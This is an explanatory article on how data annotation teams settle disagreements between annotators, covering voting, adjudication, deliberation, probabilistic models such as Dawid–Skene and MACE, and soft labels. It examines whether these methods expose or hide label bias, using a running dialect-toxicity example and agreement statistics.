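# How annotation teams resolve disagreements, and whether adjudication reveals bias in datasets

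## Labels, disagreement and bias: the basic terms

Data annotation means attaching labels to data so that a computer system can learn from them or be tested against them. An item (the unit that gets a label) may be a social media post, a medical image or a pair of chatbot answers. Teams often give the same item to several annotators, the people who assign the labels, and those annotators often disagree. The team then has to decide which label enters the dataset, and how it decides affects whether a slant in the labels is exposed, removed or left unchanged.

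In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and speakers of the dialect hear nothing toxic in it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran both versions through Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The dialect version scored 95% and the other scored 6%.

Suppose a team asks three annotators whether the dialect version is offensive. Two say no. The third, who doesn't know the dialect, says yes. Those three answers, with a record of who gave which, are the individual labels. Most uses of a dataset require just one label per item. A standard classifier learns from one, and a test needs a reference label, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the system. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers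 who had worked on annotation teams. Three believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single label.

The team can settle on one label by aggregation, which combines the labels by a rule such as a majority vote, or by adjudication, in which people review the conflicting labels and decide. A majority vote labels this post inoffensive. With two annotators like the third, it would have labeled the post offensive. That is a real possibility on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where a disproportionate share of workers don't speak the dialect, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021).

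### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements are slips. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) examined 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had split three to two or four to one over offensiveness, and assigned each split a likely cause. One tweet was a harmless line about art across the world, and tiredness or haste is enough to explain why someone marked it offensive.

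Unclear guidelines cause a different kind of disagreement. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Berlin decided", where an annotator marking names can tag Berlin as a place or as an organisation. Both tags are reasonable if the guidelines don't cover cities that stand for governments, but adding one line on how to tag them resolves the disagreement.

Other items themselves lack the information needed to choose a label. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a customer's remark, "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich". Most annotators labelled its sentiment negative and a minority chose neutral, and the text doesn't make clear whether the writer was annoyed. Harvey and colleagues distinguish these two situations by whether the missing information should have been in the instructions or in the data. The distinction is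 less clear in practice. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) treats ambiguity as an interaction between instructions and data, so that an ambiguous item is a corner case of a particular set of guidelines. A rule such as "when in doubt, choose neutral" would determine the label for the sandwich remark without establishing whether the customer was annoyed.

The dialect post is a different kind of case, because it has a correct answer that some people know. The third annotator lacks the expertise to recognize it. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a similar finding that community insiders and academics label gang-related language differently. They also point out that experts may be in the minority on complex tasks, in which case a majority vote would overrule them.

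Finally, people who understand an item equally well may label it differently because their values or experience differ. One tweet in the collection that Sandri and colleagues studied predicted that the second wave of covid would "be a bitch". Some readers find the word offensive wherever it occurs and others no longer do, so more information about the tweet would not resolve their disagreement.

Sandri and colleagues attributed 1,699 of their 2,574 splits, about two thirds, to subjectivity. They attributed 503 to ambiguous language, 360 to missing information (a category that included non-standard dialect) and only 12 to slips. These figures need some care because a linguist inferred the causes from the tweets without knowing what the workers had been thinking, about 40% of the tweets got more than one cause, and the workers had already passed strict quality checks. The mix of causes also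 changes with the task.

Repeat labelling gives another reason to doubt that slips are so rare. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowd workers label 50 disputed items from each of four datasets, then label them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same answer only 74% of the time. Some apparent disagreements between two people may therefore come from one person's inconsistency, which a single round of labels can't reveal. The reasons for disagreement are also hard to label. When two researchers tried to sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, they barely agreed on two of the four datasets and agreed at most moderately on the others.

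Teams still have to try to identify the cause of a disagreement, because the remedies differ. Retraining an annotator does not fix a bad guideline. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from the instructions or the data. Teams can get better evidence by asking annotators for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset built to distinguish errors from plausible variation, pairs every label with the annotator's explanation. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) re-examined apparent disagreements over toxic Reddit comments and found that many were defensible alternative readings.

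### Noise and label bias

The causes of disagreement matter for bias because only some of them shift labels in a consistent direction. Noise is unsystematic variation, which tends to cancel out over many annotators. Label bias is error or slant that consistently goes in one direction for a particular kind of item.

Majority voting reduces random error much more than it reduces bias. If three annotators each wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts at random, their majority vote is wrong on less than 1%. If they each wrongly flag 30% of harmless posts in dialect, the vote is wrong on about 22% of those posts, even when their errors are independent. If the same phrases mislead all three, the error rate stays at 30% and the annotators don't disagree. A shared bias like this therefore causes little conflict for anyone to review.

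Sap and colleagues tested for such a slant. They collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets and told some groups of workers which dialect a tweet was probably in. On a scale from 0 to 1 for being offensive to anyone, workers without that information rated the African American English tweets 0.55 on average, and workers who had it rated them 0.44. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from the labelling. It was systematic rather than random, because it depended on whether workers had been told the likely dialect. The experiment doesn't establish which rating was right, and a wish not to seem prejudiced may explain part of the drop.

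Error is easier to define when an item has a correct label. When annotators disagree over values, there may be no correct label, and a slant then means that the labels lean towards the annotators' own views. Whether that counts as bias depends on whose judgement the dataset is supposed to represent.

### Two other things called dataset bias

People also call a dataset biased when the selection of items is skewed, even if every label is right. Collection of one Twitter dataset that Sap and colleagues examined started from 1,000 entries in an online database of hate speech terms. Of its 24,783 tweets, 19,190 are labeled "offensive" and only 4,163 are labeled neither hateful nor offensive. Those proportions are unlikely to match Twitter as a whole, however careful the annotators were. Geography can also skew the selection. Liu and Roth describe a Western tilt in many language datasets, which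 leaves models good at questions about New York or London and poor at ones about Nairobi or Manila.

Skewed selection makes label bias harder to establish. In the same Twitter dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet is in African American English has a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label. Biased annotators could cause this correlation, but so could a search that collected unusually rude tweets from one group of speakers. The experiment with dialect information avoids this problem because it uses the same tweets in every condition.

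The other meaning of dataset bias concerns accidental cues, which are features that happen to correlate with a label and that a model learns to use instead of what the label is meant to capture. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises earlier work on how words for social identities become false signals of toxicity when they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples. If most posts containing "queer" in a training set are insults, a model can learn to treat the word as evidence of an insult even when all of those posts are labelled correctly.

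All of these can be present at once. When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Twitter dataset, it wrongly flagged 46% of the African American English tweets labeled inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Because this comparison treats the dataset's labels as correct, the classifier was adding bias to any the annotators had introduced. Adjudicators can change the labels on the posts they review, but they have much less control over which posts are missing or what a model learns from the rest.

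### Measuring agreement

Teams usually summarise disagreement with a measure of inter-annotator agreement, which for two annotators is usually Cohen's kappa. Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 posts, answering yes if a post is offensive.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A says no | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 20 + 60 = 80 posts, so the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is 0.80. Some of that would happen even if each annotator answered at random while keeping to their own rate of yes and no. Both would say yes on 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of the posts and both would say no on 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875, which gives a chance agreement, *P*ₑ, of 0.575. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

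κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that the field has not agreed on one set of thresholds.

A says yes to 35 posts and B to 25, and in 15 of their 20 disagreements only A said yes. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The kappa of 0.53 doesn't reveal this imbalance. It would have been 0.52 if the disagreements had divided evenly, and 0.55 if only A had said yes in all 20. Kappa rises slightly as the disagreements become more one-sided, because annotators with different rates of yes are expected to agree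 less often by chance. A team has to look at the table to see a difference in direction, and even the table can't show whether A flags too much or B too little.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the annotators' labels were pooled and reassigned at random. It can be used with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. For the table above, it is also about 0.53.

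Both measures can be low even when annotators agree on nearly everything. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters matched on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. That happens when one rater gives every model the same score and the other differs once. Chance agreement is then also 13 out of 14, so the observed agreement is no better than chance, and alpha is zero too. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a case with 78.6% exact agreement and a kappa of −0.11, again because almost all the ratings fell into one category.

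Smaller gaps between raw agreement and kappa are common. In the study by Sap and colleagues, workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone (kappa 0.48) and 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally (kappa 0.30). Some papers, including *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), therefore report the raw percentage next to the corrected figures.

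The low kappa values are a reason to doubt agreement on the rare label, not just a quirk of the formula. If offensive posts are rare, two annotators can agree on 95% of a dataset by saying no to almost everything, without showing any ability to pick out the same offensive posts. In toxicity data, the rare label is often the one people care about. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high values, so those call for caution too.

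### Detection, correction and visibility

Suppose a set of labels leans one way for some kind of item, and a team reviews the conflicts between annotators. Does anyone notice the lean? Do the final labels lean less than the annotators' original labels? Could someone who has only the finished dataset tell that there had been a problem?

A team may correct biased labels, notice the bias or disclose it without doing all three. A reviewer who knows African American English may overrule the third annotator on "I saw his ass yesterday", correcting that label without noticing any pattern. Another team may notice the pattern but leave the labels unchanged because its guidelines count every swear word as offensive. A third team may notice the pattern and correct it throughout the dataset, but publish only the final labels, which don't show that the annotators disagreed.

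## Methods for settling a disagreement

Suppose annotators A and B mark a post offensive and C marks it inoffensive. The team can count the votes, bring in someone else, ask the three to talk it over, drop the post, weight each vote by how accurate that annotator seems to be, or keep all three labels. These methods can produce different labels, and some keep more of a record of the disagreement than others. Sources don't agree on what to call them. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) use "adjudication" for voting and statistical models as well as human review.

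### Voting and tie-breaking

Majority voting assigns the label that most annotators chose, so a post that two of three annotators call offensive is labelled offensive. Dataset papers report this method more often than any other, and it needs only the labels. It gives every annotator equal weight, which makes sense only if they are about equally good at the task. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from Disagreement* that it also ignores how hard the item is. If the team publishes only the winning label, nobody else can tell a 2–1 split from a unanimous vote or see who dissented.

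A supermajority rule requires more agreement than a simple majority, such as at most one dissenting label or complete agreement. In the earlier example, three annotators each wrongly flag 30% of harmless posts in dialect, and a majority vote is wrong on about 22% of them. Requiring unanimity settles only 37% of the posts, and about 7% of the posts it settles are labeled wrong. The other 63% still need labels, so a strict voting rule always needs to be paired with a second method.

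Ordinary votes can also end without a winner if the number of annotators is even or there are more than two possible labels. Teams then discard the item or ask one more annotator, often an expert or an experienced crowd worker. A team can plan for this by having two annotators label everything and a third label only the items on which they differ. If the first two disagree on 20 of 100 posts, the team collects 220 labels instead of 300. For a yes-or-no question, the final labels are the same as if all three had labeled everything, because the third annotator can't overturn two matching votes. But the third annotator alone decides all 20 disputed posts, so any bias that person has directly affects those labels. The team also doesn't learn where the third annotator would have disagreed with the first two when they agreed, which might have been the only sign of a mistake they shared.

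### A senior adjudicator

An adjudicator settles a disagreement by re-examining the item instead of counting labels. Uma and colleagues describe a standard arrangement for large expert projects, in which two or three experts label each item and adjudication then produces a single "gold" label. The creators of OntoNotes, a large collection of text annotated for grammar and meaning, worked this way. An adjudicator can correct a mistake that most of the annotators made, and can choose a label that none of them gave. Klie and colleagues call the method slow and expensive, although a team can save effort by automatically accepting items on which the annotators agree.

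The method assumes that the adjudicator, who may be one person, a panel or an AI model, judges better than the annotators. That is doubtful when the categories overlap. The image collection LabelMe has separate categories for "street", "inside city" and "tall building", although many photographs fit all three. The crowd's majority label was "inside city" for 26% of the images with the reference label "street". When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three, the majority label matched the reference label on 95% of images, 18% more than before. Much of the crowd's apparent error had therefore come from the categories, and an expert who has to pick one of them for each photograph can only add another preference.

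Teams vary in how much they record about an adjudicated disagreement. Some keep only the final label. The most thorough also keep the original labels, the adjudicator's name and the reason for the decision.

### How software routes disputed items

Potato's *Adjudication Mode*, a manual page for an annotation tool, describes a fairly complete version of this process. Once at least two annotators have labeled an item, the software calculates the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. If the annotators answered several questions about the item, it averages the shares. Items that score below 0.75 go into a queue for the adjudicator, with the lowest agreement first. The team can change both the two-annotator minimum and the 0.75 threshold.

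The post that A, B and C labelled scores 0.33, because only one of the three pairs matches, so it goes to the adjudicator. Some disagreements are never adjudicated. One dissenter among seven annotators lowers the score to 0.71, but one among eight leaves it at exactly 0.75, which counts as resolved. Averaging scores across questions can also keep a disagreement from the adjudicator. If A, B and C split 2–1 on offensiveness but agree on two other questions about the same post, the average is 0.78 and the post counts as resolved.

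For each queued item, the adjudicator sees the text, every annotator's label, the agreement score and the time each annotator took, with a warning next to anyone who took less than two seconds. The adjudicator also sees the annotators' names, unless the team hides them to reduce bias. The adjudicator picks a label, rates their confidence as high, medium or low, and can tag the cause of the disagreement as ambiguous text, a gap in the guidelines, annotator error, an edge case, subjectivity or something else. They can also tick a separate checkbox to flag the item for a change to the guidelines. The software stores all of this, along with whose label the adjudicator adopted and how long the decision took.

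A team could use these records to notice a pattern, such as one annotator repeatedly losing disputes over the same kind of post, but the finished dataset contains less of this information. Potato's export file shows whether each item was unanimous or adjudicated and, if adjudicated, by whom and with what confidence. Its listed fields don't include the individual labels, the cause tags or the notes. By default, the export also omits disagreements that no adjudicator ruled on, which would include items whose agreement scores were too high to enter the queue. Unanimous items skip adjudication unless the team sets Potato to send everything to the adjudicator, so biases that the annotators share normally get no review.

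### Discussion until consensus

In deliberation, annotators who disagree see one another's labels, explain their reasons and may change their answers. An item gets its final label when they all agree, so the team needs a fallback, such as an adjudicator, for when they don't. This method relies on the assumption that people are swayed by good reasons and not by seniority, confidence or being outnumbered, which experiments can test. Discussion can produce a very rich record because annotators have to explain why they chose a label. But if the team overwrites the original labels with the agreed one, the annotators will appear to have agreed from the start.

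Annotators can also review one another's reasons in writing without having to reach a consensus. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how four annotators built VariErr NLI, a dataset of labels paired with explanations, in two rounds. They first labelled 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another, writing 1,933 explanations for their labels. In the second round, they judged whether each label was valid given its explanation, making 7,732 judgements in total. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator who chose it later rejects it, and is more likely to be a legitimate alternative if the others accept it without having chosen it themselves.

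### Dropping disputed items

Some researchers would leave out disputed items. According to Uma and colleagues, they argue that these items add noise to training and can't fairly test a system. But the remaining items won't represent the whole dataset if annotators disagree more about one kind of item than another.

Suppose the three annotators each wrongly flag 30% of harmless dialect posts but only 5% of harmless posts in standard English. If the team keeps only unanimous posts, it keeps 86% of the harmless standard posts and 37% of the harmless dialect ones. A smaller share of the remaining dialect posts is mislabeled, but harmless dialect posts are now heavily underrepresented. Filtering has replaced some of the label bias with selection bias, and a reader who sees only the finished dataset can't tell what is missing. Klie and colleagues advise teams to find out why annotators disagree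 before filtering, and to favor improving the guidelines over filtering.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Probabilistic aggregation works like a vote but gives more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the true answers. One of their examples uses anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

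The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. It has two sets of unknown quantities:

- The prior, π, gives the share of items in each class, so πₖ is the probability that an item belongs to class *k* before anyone labels it.
- Each annotator *j* has a confusion matrix, θⱼ. The entry θⱼ(*k*, *l*) is the probability that *j* gives label *l* to an item whose true label is *k*.

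The model also assumes that annotators err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that annotator *j* gave item *i*, the probability that the item belongs to class *k* is then

P(*k* | labels) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*m*, *y*ᵢⱼ)

The numerator multiplies the prior for class *k* by the probability of each annotator's answer if *k* were correct. The denominator adds up this product over all classes, so the probabilities sum to 1.

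Suppose A and B label a post offensive and C labels it inoffensive. A and B are right 60% of the time and C is right 95% of the time, whichever label is correct, and half of all posts are offensive. If the post is offensive, A and B are right and C is wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If it is inoffensive, A and B are wrong and C is right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. Because offensive and inoffensive posts are equally common, the probability that the post is offensive is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.152), or about 0.11. The model therefore labels the post inoffensive, although the majority labeled it offensive. It would take eight annotators like A and B, all answering "offensive", to outweigh C.

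When a probabilistic model settles a disagreement, the prior probability of each category can affect the result as much as the annotators do. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two of three annotators choose a category that contains only 20% of items, and the model gives that category a probability of 0.11. With equal priors, the same labels and annotator confusion matrices would give it 0.34.

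A full matrix also holds more information than a single accuracy figure. An annotator who labels nearly everything "offensive" gives little information with that label but a lot with "inoffensive". Passonneau and Carpenter note that biased annotators can therefore still be useful, while an annotator whose answers are unrelated to the true label has no effect on the result.

In practice nobody knows the accuracies in advance. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the true labels, usually each item's vote shares, so a 2–1 post counts as two thirds of an offensive post and one third of an inoffensive one. It then alternates between two steps:

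1. Estimate the prior and the matrices from the current label probabilities. πₖ is the average probability of class *k* over all items. To get θⱼ(*k*, *l*), add up the probability of class *k* over the items to which *j* gave label *l*, and divide by its sum over all the items *j* labelled.
2. Use the new prior and matrices in the formula above to recalculate the label probabilities for every item.

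The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing appreciably. This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". With little data, the estimates can become extreme. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which would mean that an annotator never or always makes a particular mistake. By default, their software makes the estimates less extreme by adding an assumption equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings per class at 60% accuracy.

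The output gives a probability for every label and an error profile for every annotator, but a team that publishes only the most likely labels discards both. A profile can show that an annotator flags too much, but it combines errors across all kinds of items. Suppose an annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless standard posts and 30% of harmless dialect posts, and a tenth of all harmless posts are in dialect. The profile would show only the combined error rate of 7.5%, which is unremarkable.

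MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a simpler model of the same kind. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. The model assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", which means answering without regard to the item, and it estimates how often each annotator spams. On 800 items about whether one sentence implies another, MACE matched the expert labels 93% of the time, compared with 90% for majority voting. It can also leave uncertain items unlabelled, and its accuracy rose to 95% when the least certain 10% were left out.

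Simulations can show larger gains. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points. The gain fell to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial annotators and rose to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. The simulated conditions were favourable, because every item had one true label and the annotators voted independently.

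### Estimating reliability without reference labels

With reference labels, the team could measure C's 95% accuracy by scoring C's answers against them. Without them, the model has to estimate accuracy from how the annotators' labels match, which works if their errors are independent. A and B, at 60% accuracy each, would then agree with each other on 52% of posts and with C on 59%, which would identify C as the most accurate of the three.

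Suppose A and B are still right 60% of the time but misread the same posts, perhaps because neither knows the dialect. They agree with each other every time, and each still agrees with C on 59% of posts. The best-fitting explanation is that A and B are always right and C is right 59% of the time. The disputed post is then labeled offensive with near certainty, and C, the only annotator who could read it, gets the lowest score.

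The same can happen to an annotator with a valid minority reading. Xu and Jurgens describe models of this type as attributing disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested the consequences with 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. The two groups had opposite true opinions on some of the 500 items. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related models recovered the majority's labels well, but recovered the minority's less accurately as the share of divisive items grew. Much of that decline was inevitable, since a single label can't match two opposite opinions.

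MACE's reliability scores also correlated less strongly with annotators' true competence (0.58) than those of NUTMEG (0.81), the paper's own model, which estimates a separate label for each group. The correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority annotators, so this result isn't direct evidence that MACE penalises the minority. It doesn't rule that out either, because the correlation within a group stays the same if every score in the group is too low by the same amount.

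*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of filtering out spammers on two datasets of real annotators in which the spammers were known. In one, 123 people rated harmful language, and the other was a survey of 207 crowd workers. The study ranked annotators by MACE score, by average kappa with the others and by a third agreement-based measure, then removed those at the bottom. These methods often removed people who honestly disagreed. Most spammers' answers had a distribution much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat a single answer, which can produce quite high agreement. The paper recommends removing fewer than 5% of annotators, because beyond that all the methods pushed the average label away from that of the genuine annotators. In the survey, no amount of removal identified spammers more accurately than treating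 everyone as genuine.

Adding control items with known answers can anchor the estimates, and Hovy and colleagues found that it made MACE more accurate. For the dialect post, though, this helps only if the person who wrote the answers knows the dialect.

### Keeping every label

Instead of choosing one label, a team can store the annotators' labels as a distribution, or soft label. For this post it would be two thirds offensive and one third inoffensive. A classifier can learn directly from this distribution, typically by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ, where *p* is the annotators' distribution and *q* is the classifier's prediction. A prediction of 99% offensive has a loss of 0.01 if the target is the single label "offensive", but 1.54 if the target is the soft label. Predicting two thirds offensive gives the lowest possible loss for the soft label, 0.64. *Distributions In,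 Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this kind of training on the grounds that single labels produce false confidence about ambiguous items.

Uma and colleagues compared the approaches on several datasets. Soft labels gave better results than gold labels where each item had many labels from good annotators. On the other datasets, a combination of gold and soft labels generally did best on conventional accuracy measures. The number of labels matters because a small sample of annotators can misrepresent how readers divide. If exactly half of all readers found a post offensive, three annotators could never split evenly, and they would be unanimous a quarter of the time.

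A soft label also omits who gave which answer. A label of two-thirds offensive could mean that one annotator made a mistake, or that the only annotator who speaks the dialect disagreed with the others. The datasets that Leonardelli and colleagues released keep this information by listing every annotator's ID and label next to the hard and soft labels, with the annotators' age and gender in a separate file. In one of these datasets, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 suggests that the questions are slightly close, although none of the four gave a slightly positive rating.

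A team can also keep one label per group of annotators. NUTMEG does this for groups that the team defines, such as age or race, while *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) forms the groups from annotators who tend to agree. Small groups need a lot of labels per item. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five labels per item were enough to recover a minority's views with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but more than 15 were necessary when it made up 10%.

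Klie and colleagues recommend publishing the individual labels even when the team also settles on one label per item. Other people can then look for bias or apply a different rule, although annotators' personal details need careful handling. If the team leaves a disagreement unresolved, someone still has to make the decision later. A moderation filter either removes the post or leaves it up, and the threshold its operators choose determines whether C's dissent affects the outcome.

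## How teams settle disagreements in practice and how long it takes

Majority vote is the method research teams most often report for settling disagreements between annotators. Klie and colleagues found this when they examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Many of those teams had nothing to settle, because they had collected their labels automatically or had paid people to write text instead of labelling it. Of the roughly 200 papers in which a team might have had to turn several labels into one, nearly half don't clearly explain how the team handled disagreements.

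| How the team settled disagreements | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68 | 34% |
| Manual curation | 29 | 14% |
| Probabilistic aggregation | 2 | 1% |
| Another method | 5 | 2% |
| Unclear or not reported | 92 | 46% |

Manual curation here means that an adjudicator decides. In 8% of the papers, the team combined methods by voting first and then asking more workers or experts to break ties.

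Of the 104 methods that teams reported, 68 were votes, which don't require anyone to re-examine the item, so most of these datasets had little or no human review that could have revealed a bias.

### How far to trust the counts

Klie alone coded the papers, which took more than 100 hours. A single coder can't produce an agreement score, so the study doesn't show how often another reader would have classified a paper differently. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could happen fairly often. At least two people read each paper in a small sample and recorded 26 details of how its annotators had worked, such as their training and pay. Before adjudication, the readers' agreement was modest, with an alpha of 0.585. Papers often describe annotation so vaguely that careful readers interpret them differently.

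The choice of papers also affects the counts. Klie and colleagues started from Papers With Code, a volunteer-maintained catalogue of datasets, and kept only papers from leading conferences and journals in language technology. They checked the catalogue against a random sample of 500 papers from the same outlets. It listed only 172 of the 622 datasets those papers used, and these tended to be more popular. They expect quality control elsewhere to be worse and call their figures an optimistic estimate. Companies rarely publish their datasets, so the study provides little evidence about commercial practice.

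The 14% could also be too low, because some teams may have used an adjudicator without mentioning it. Nobody can tell from the papers how many of the 92 unclear cases were like this and how many had no procedure worth describing. Either way, someone using the dataset can't find out whether a person ever reviewed the conflicts.

Settling disagreements doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Only 18% of the papers with human annotators reported an estimated error rate for the finished data, and the median estimate was 6%. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for identifying relations between people, organisations and other things named in a text, checked 300 items after adjudication and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Sample size can't explain so large a gap, although Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger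 samples. If the 300 items were a random sample, the true rate by the creators' own standard would be between about 4% and 10%. The later team probably rejected labels that the creators considered correct, as a team that checks its own work can easily repeat the judgements that produced the errors.

### Newer counts and written policies

Majority voting is also common among hate speech datasets. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of how such datasets define and label hate speech, lists 48 that used it, at least four of which also brought in additional annotators. The list includes the 24,783 tweets in which Sap and colleagues found a correlation between African American English and the "offensive" label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority voting standard practice and a primary source of demographic discrimination. That criticism doesn't apply when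 annotators all share a bias, because there are then no dissenting labels to discard.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues conducted the largest recent audit of how papers report annotation. They used the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers often reported how teams recruited annotators and how many items the annotators labelled. They often omitted how teams adjudicated disagreements and how well annotators agreed, especially when the annotators were judging a model's output rather than building a dataset. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

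The model matched the adjudicated human labels about as well as the human readers matched one another (alpha 0.606). Both levels of agreement are probably inflated, because the human-labelled set left out the most confusing papers. The team started with 61 papers and kept 41, excluding those where a third reader couldn't settle how many annotation tasks they contained or where at least two readers found more than three difficult tasks. The model may have processed similar papers among the 1,603.

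In an earlier study, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), Geiger and colleagues looked outside the specialist literature on datasets, at papers that applied machine learning to Twitter posts. They checked whether each paper identified the annotators, described their training and stated whether several people had labelled the same items independently. The papers varied widely on all three points. Their authors mostly wanted a working classifier and had less reason to document the labels than someone publishing a dataset for others to use.

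Some recent papers do set out their rules in full, and these rules are more elaborate than a category such as "majority vote" suggests. *EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of events described in documents, has a policy for three annotators:

1. If all three agree, their answer becomes the reference label.
2. If two agree, the third sees the others' answers and labels the item again. If the third annotator still disagrees, an expert decides and may choose an answer that nobody gave.
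3. If all three differ, they all start again and repeat the process until at least two agree.

Only the annotator in the minority has to reconsider. If that annotator changes their answer, the item enters the dataset without the expert seeing it. This saves expert time and works well when the minority answer is a careless mistake. But if the other two have made the same mistake, the policy pressures the one annotator who was right to change their answer.

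*Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes a different process for labelling a writer's position on a target. Three annotators, one of them a senior reviewer, vote on disputed items or discuss them briefly. If an item is still too ambiguous, the team removes it. One stated purpose is to stop difficult cases from "artificially lowering" the agreement score. The resulting score covers only the remaining items, so it overstates how well the annotators agreed on the original set.

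Adjudication can also help explain why annotators disagreed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in AI-written medical answers, used two separate reviews to find out whether an annotator had missed information, chosen the wrong label or held a different opinion. One review was done by a medical expert and the other against authoritative published sources. In both, the reviewer first looked for errors in the passage and rated their severity, then went through the comments on errors that others had identified. This order let the reviewer form a view of the passage before reading anyone else's reasons. The review against published sources adds a check that doesn't depend on one expert's opinion. Both reviews take more work than counting votes, and few teams are likely to do them for every item.

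### What practitioners report about time

Papers rarely mention how long a team spent on its disagreements, so researchers have asked practitioners. In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 people in the United States who worked on language datasets. Thirty reported that their projects typically allocated a moderate to substantial amount of time to "resolving potential conflicts of opinion among data annotators".

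The question offered five answers: none, very little, some, significant and not applicable. The questionnaire defined "some" as a moderate portion of time and "significant" as a substantial amount, without mentioning hours or a share of the project, so two people who each spent an hour a week could choose different answers. The published result also combines these two answers, so readers can't tell how many people chose "significant".

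Some respondents may not have known how much time their projects set aside for discussion. Only 20 of the 47 had organised or managed annotation projects, so at least ten of the 30 had not, though they may have taken part in discussions as annotators.

The researchers found respondents through social media, mailing lists and professional contacts, including at Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Much of the outreach went through networks of people concerned with fairness in AI, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that those who replied may have already been interested in the subject. Such people may work on projects that take disagreement unusually seriously, or may notice it more. Even if the sample had been random, 30 out of 47 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about half to three quarters of all practitioners.

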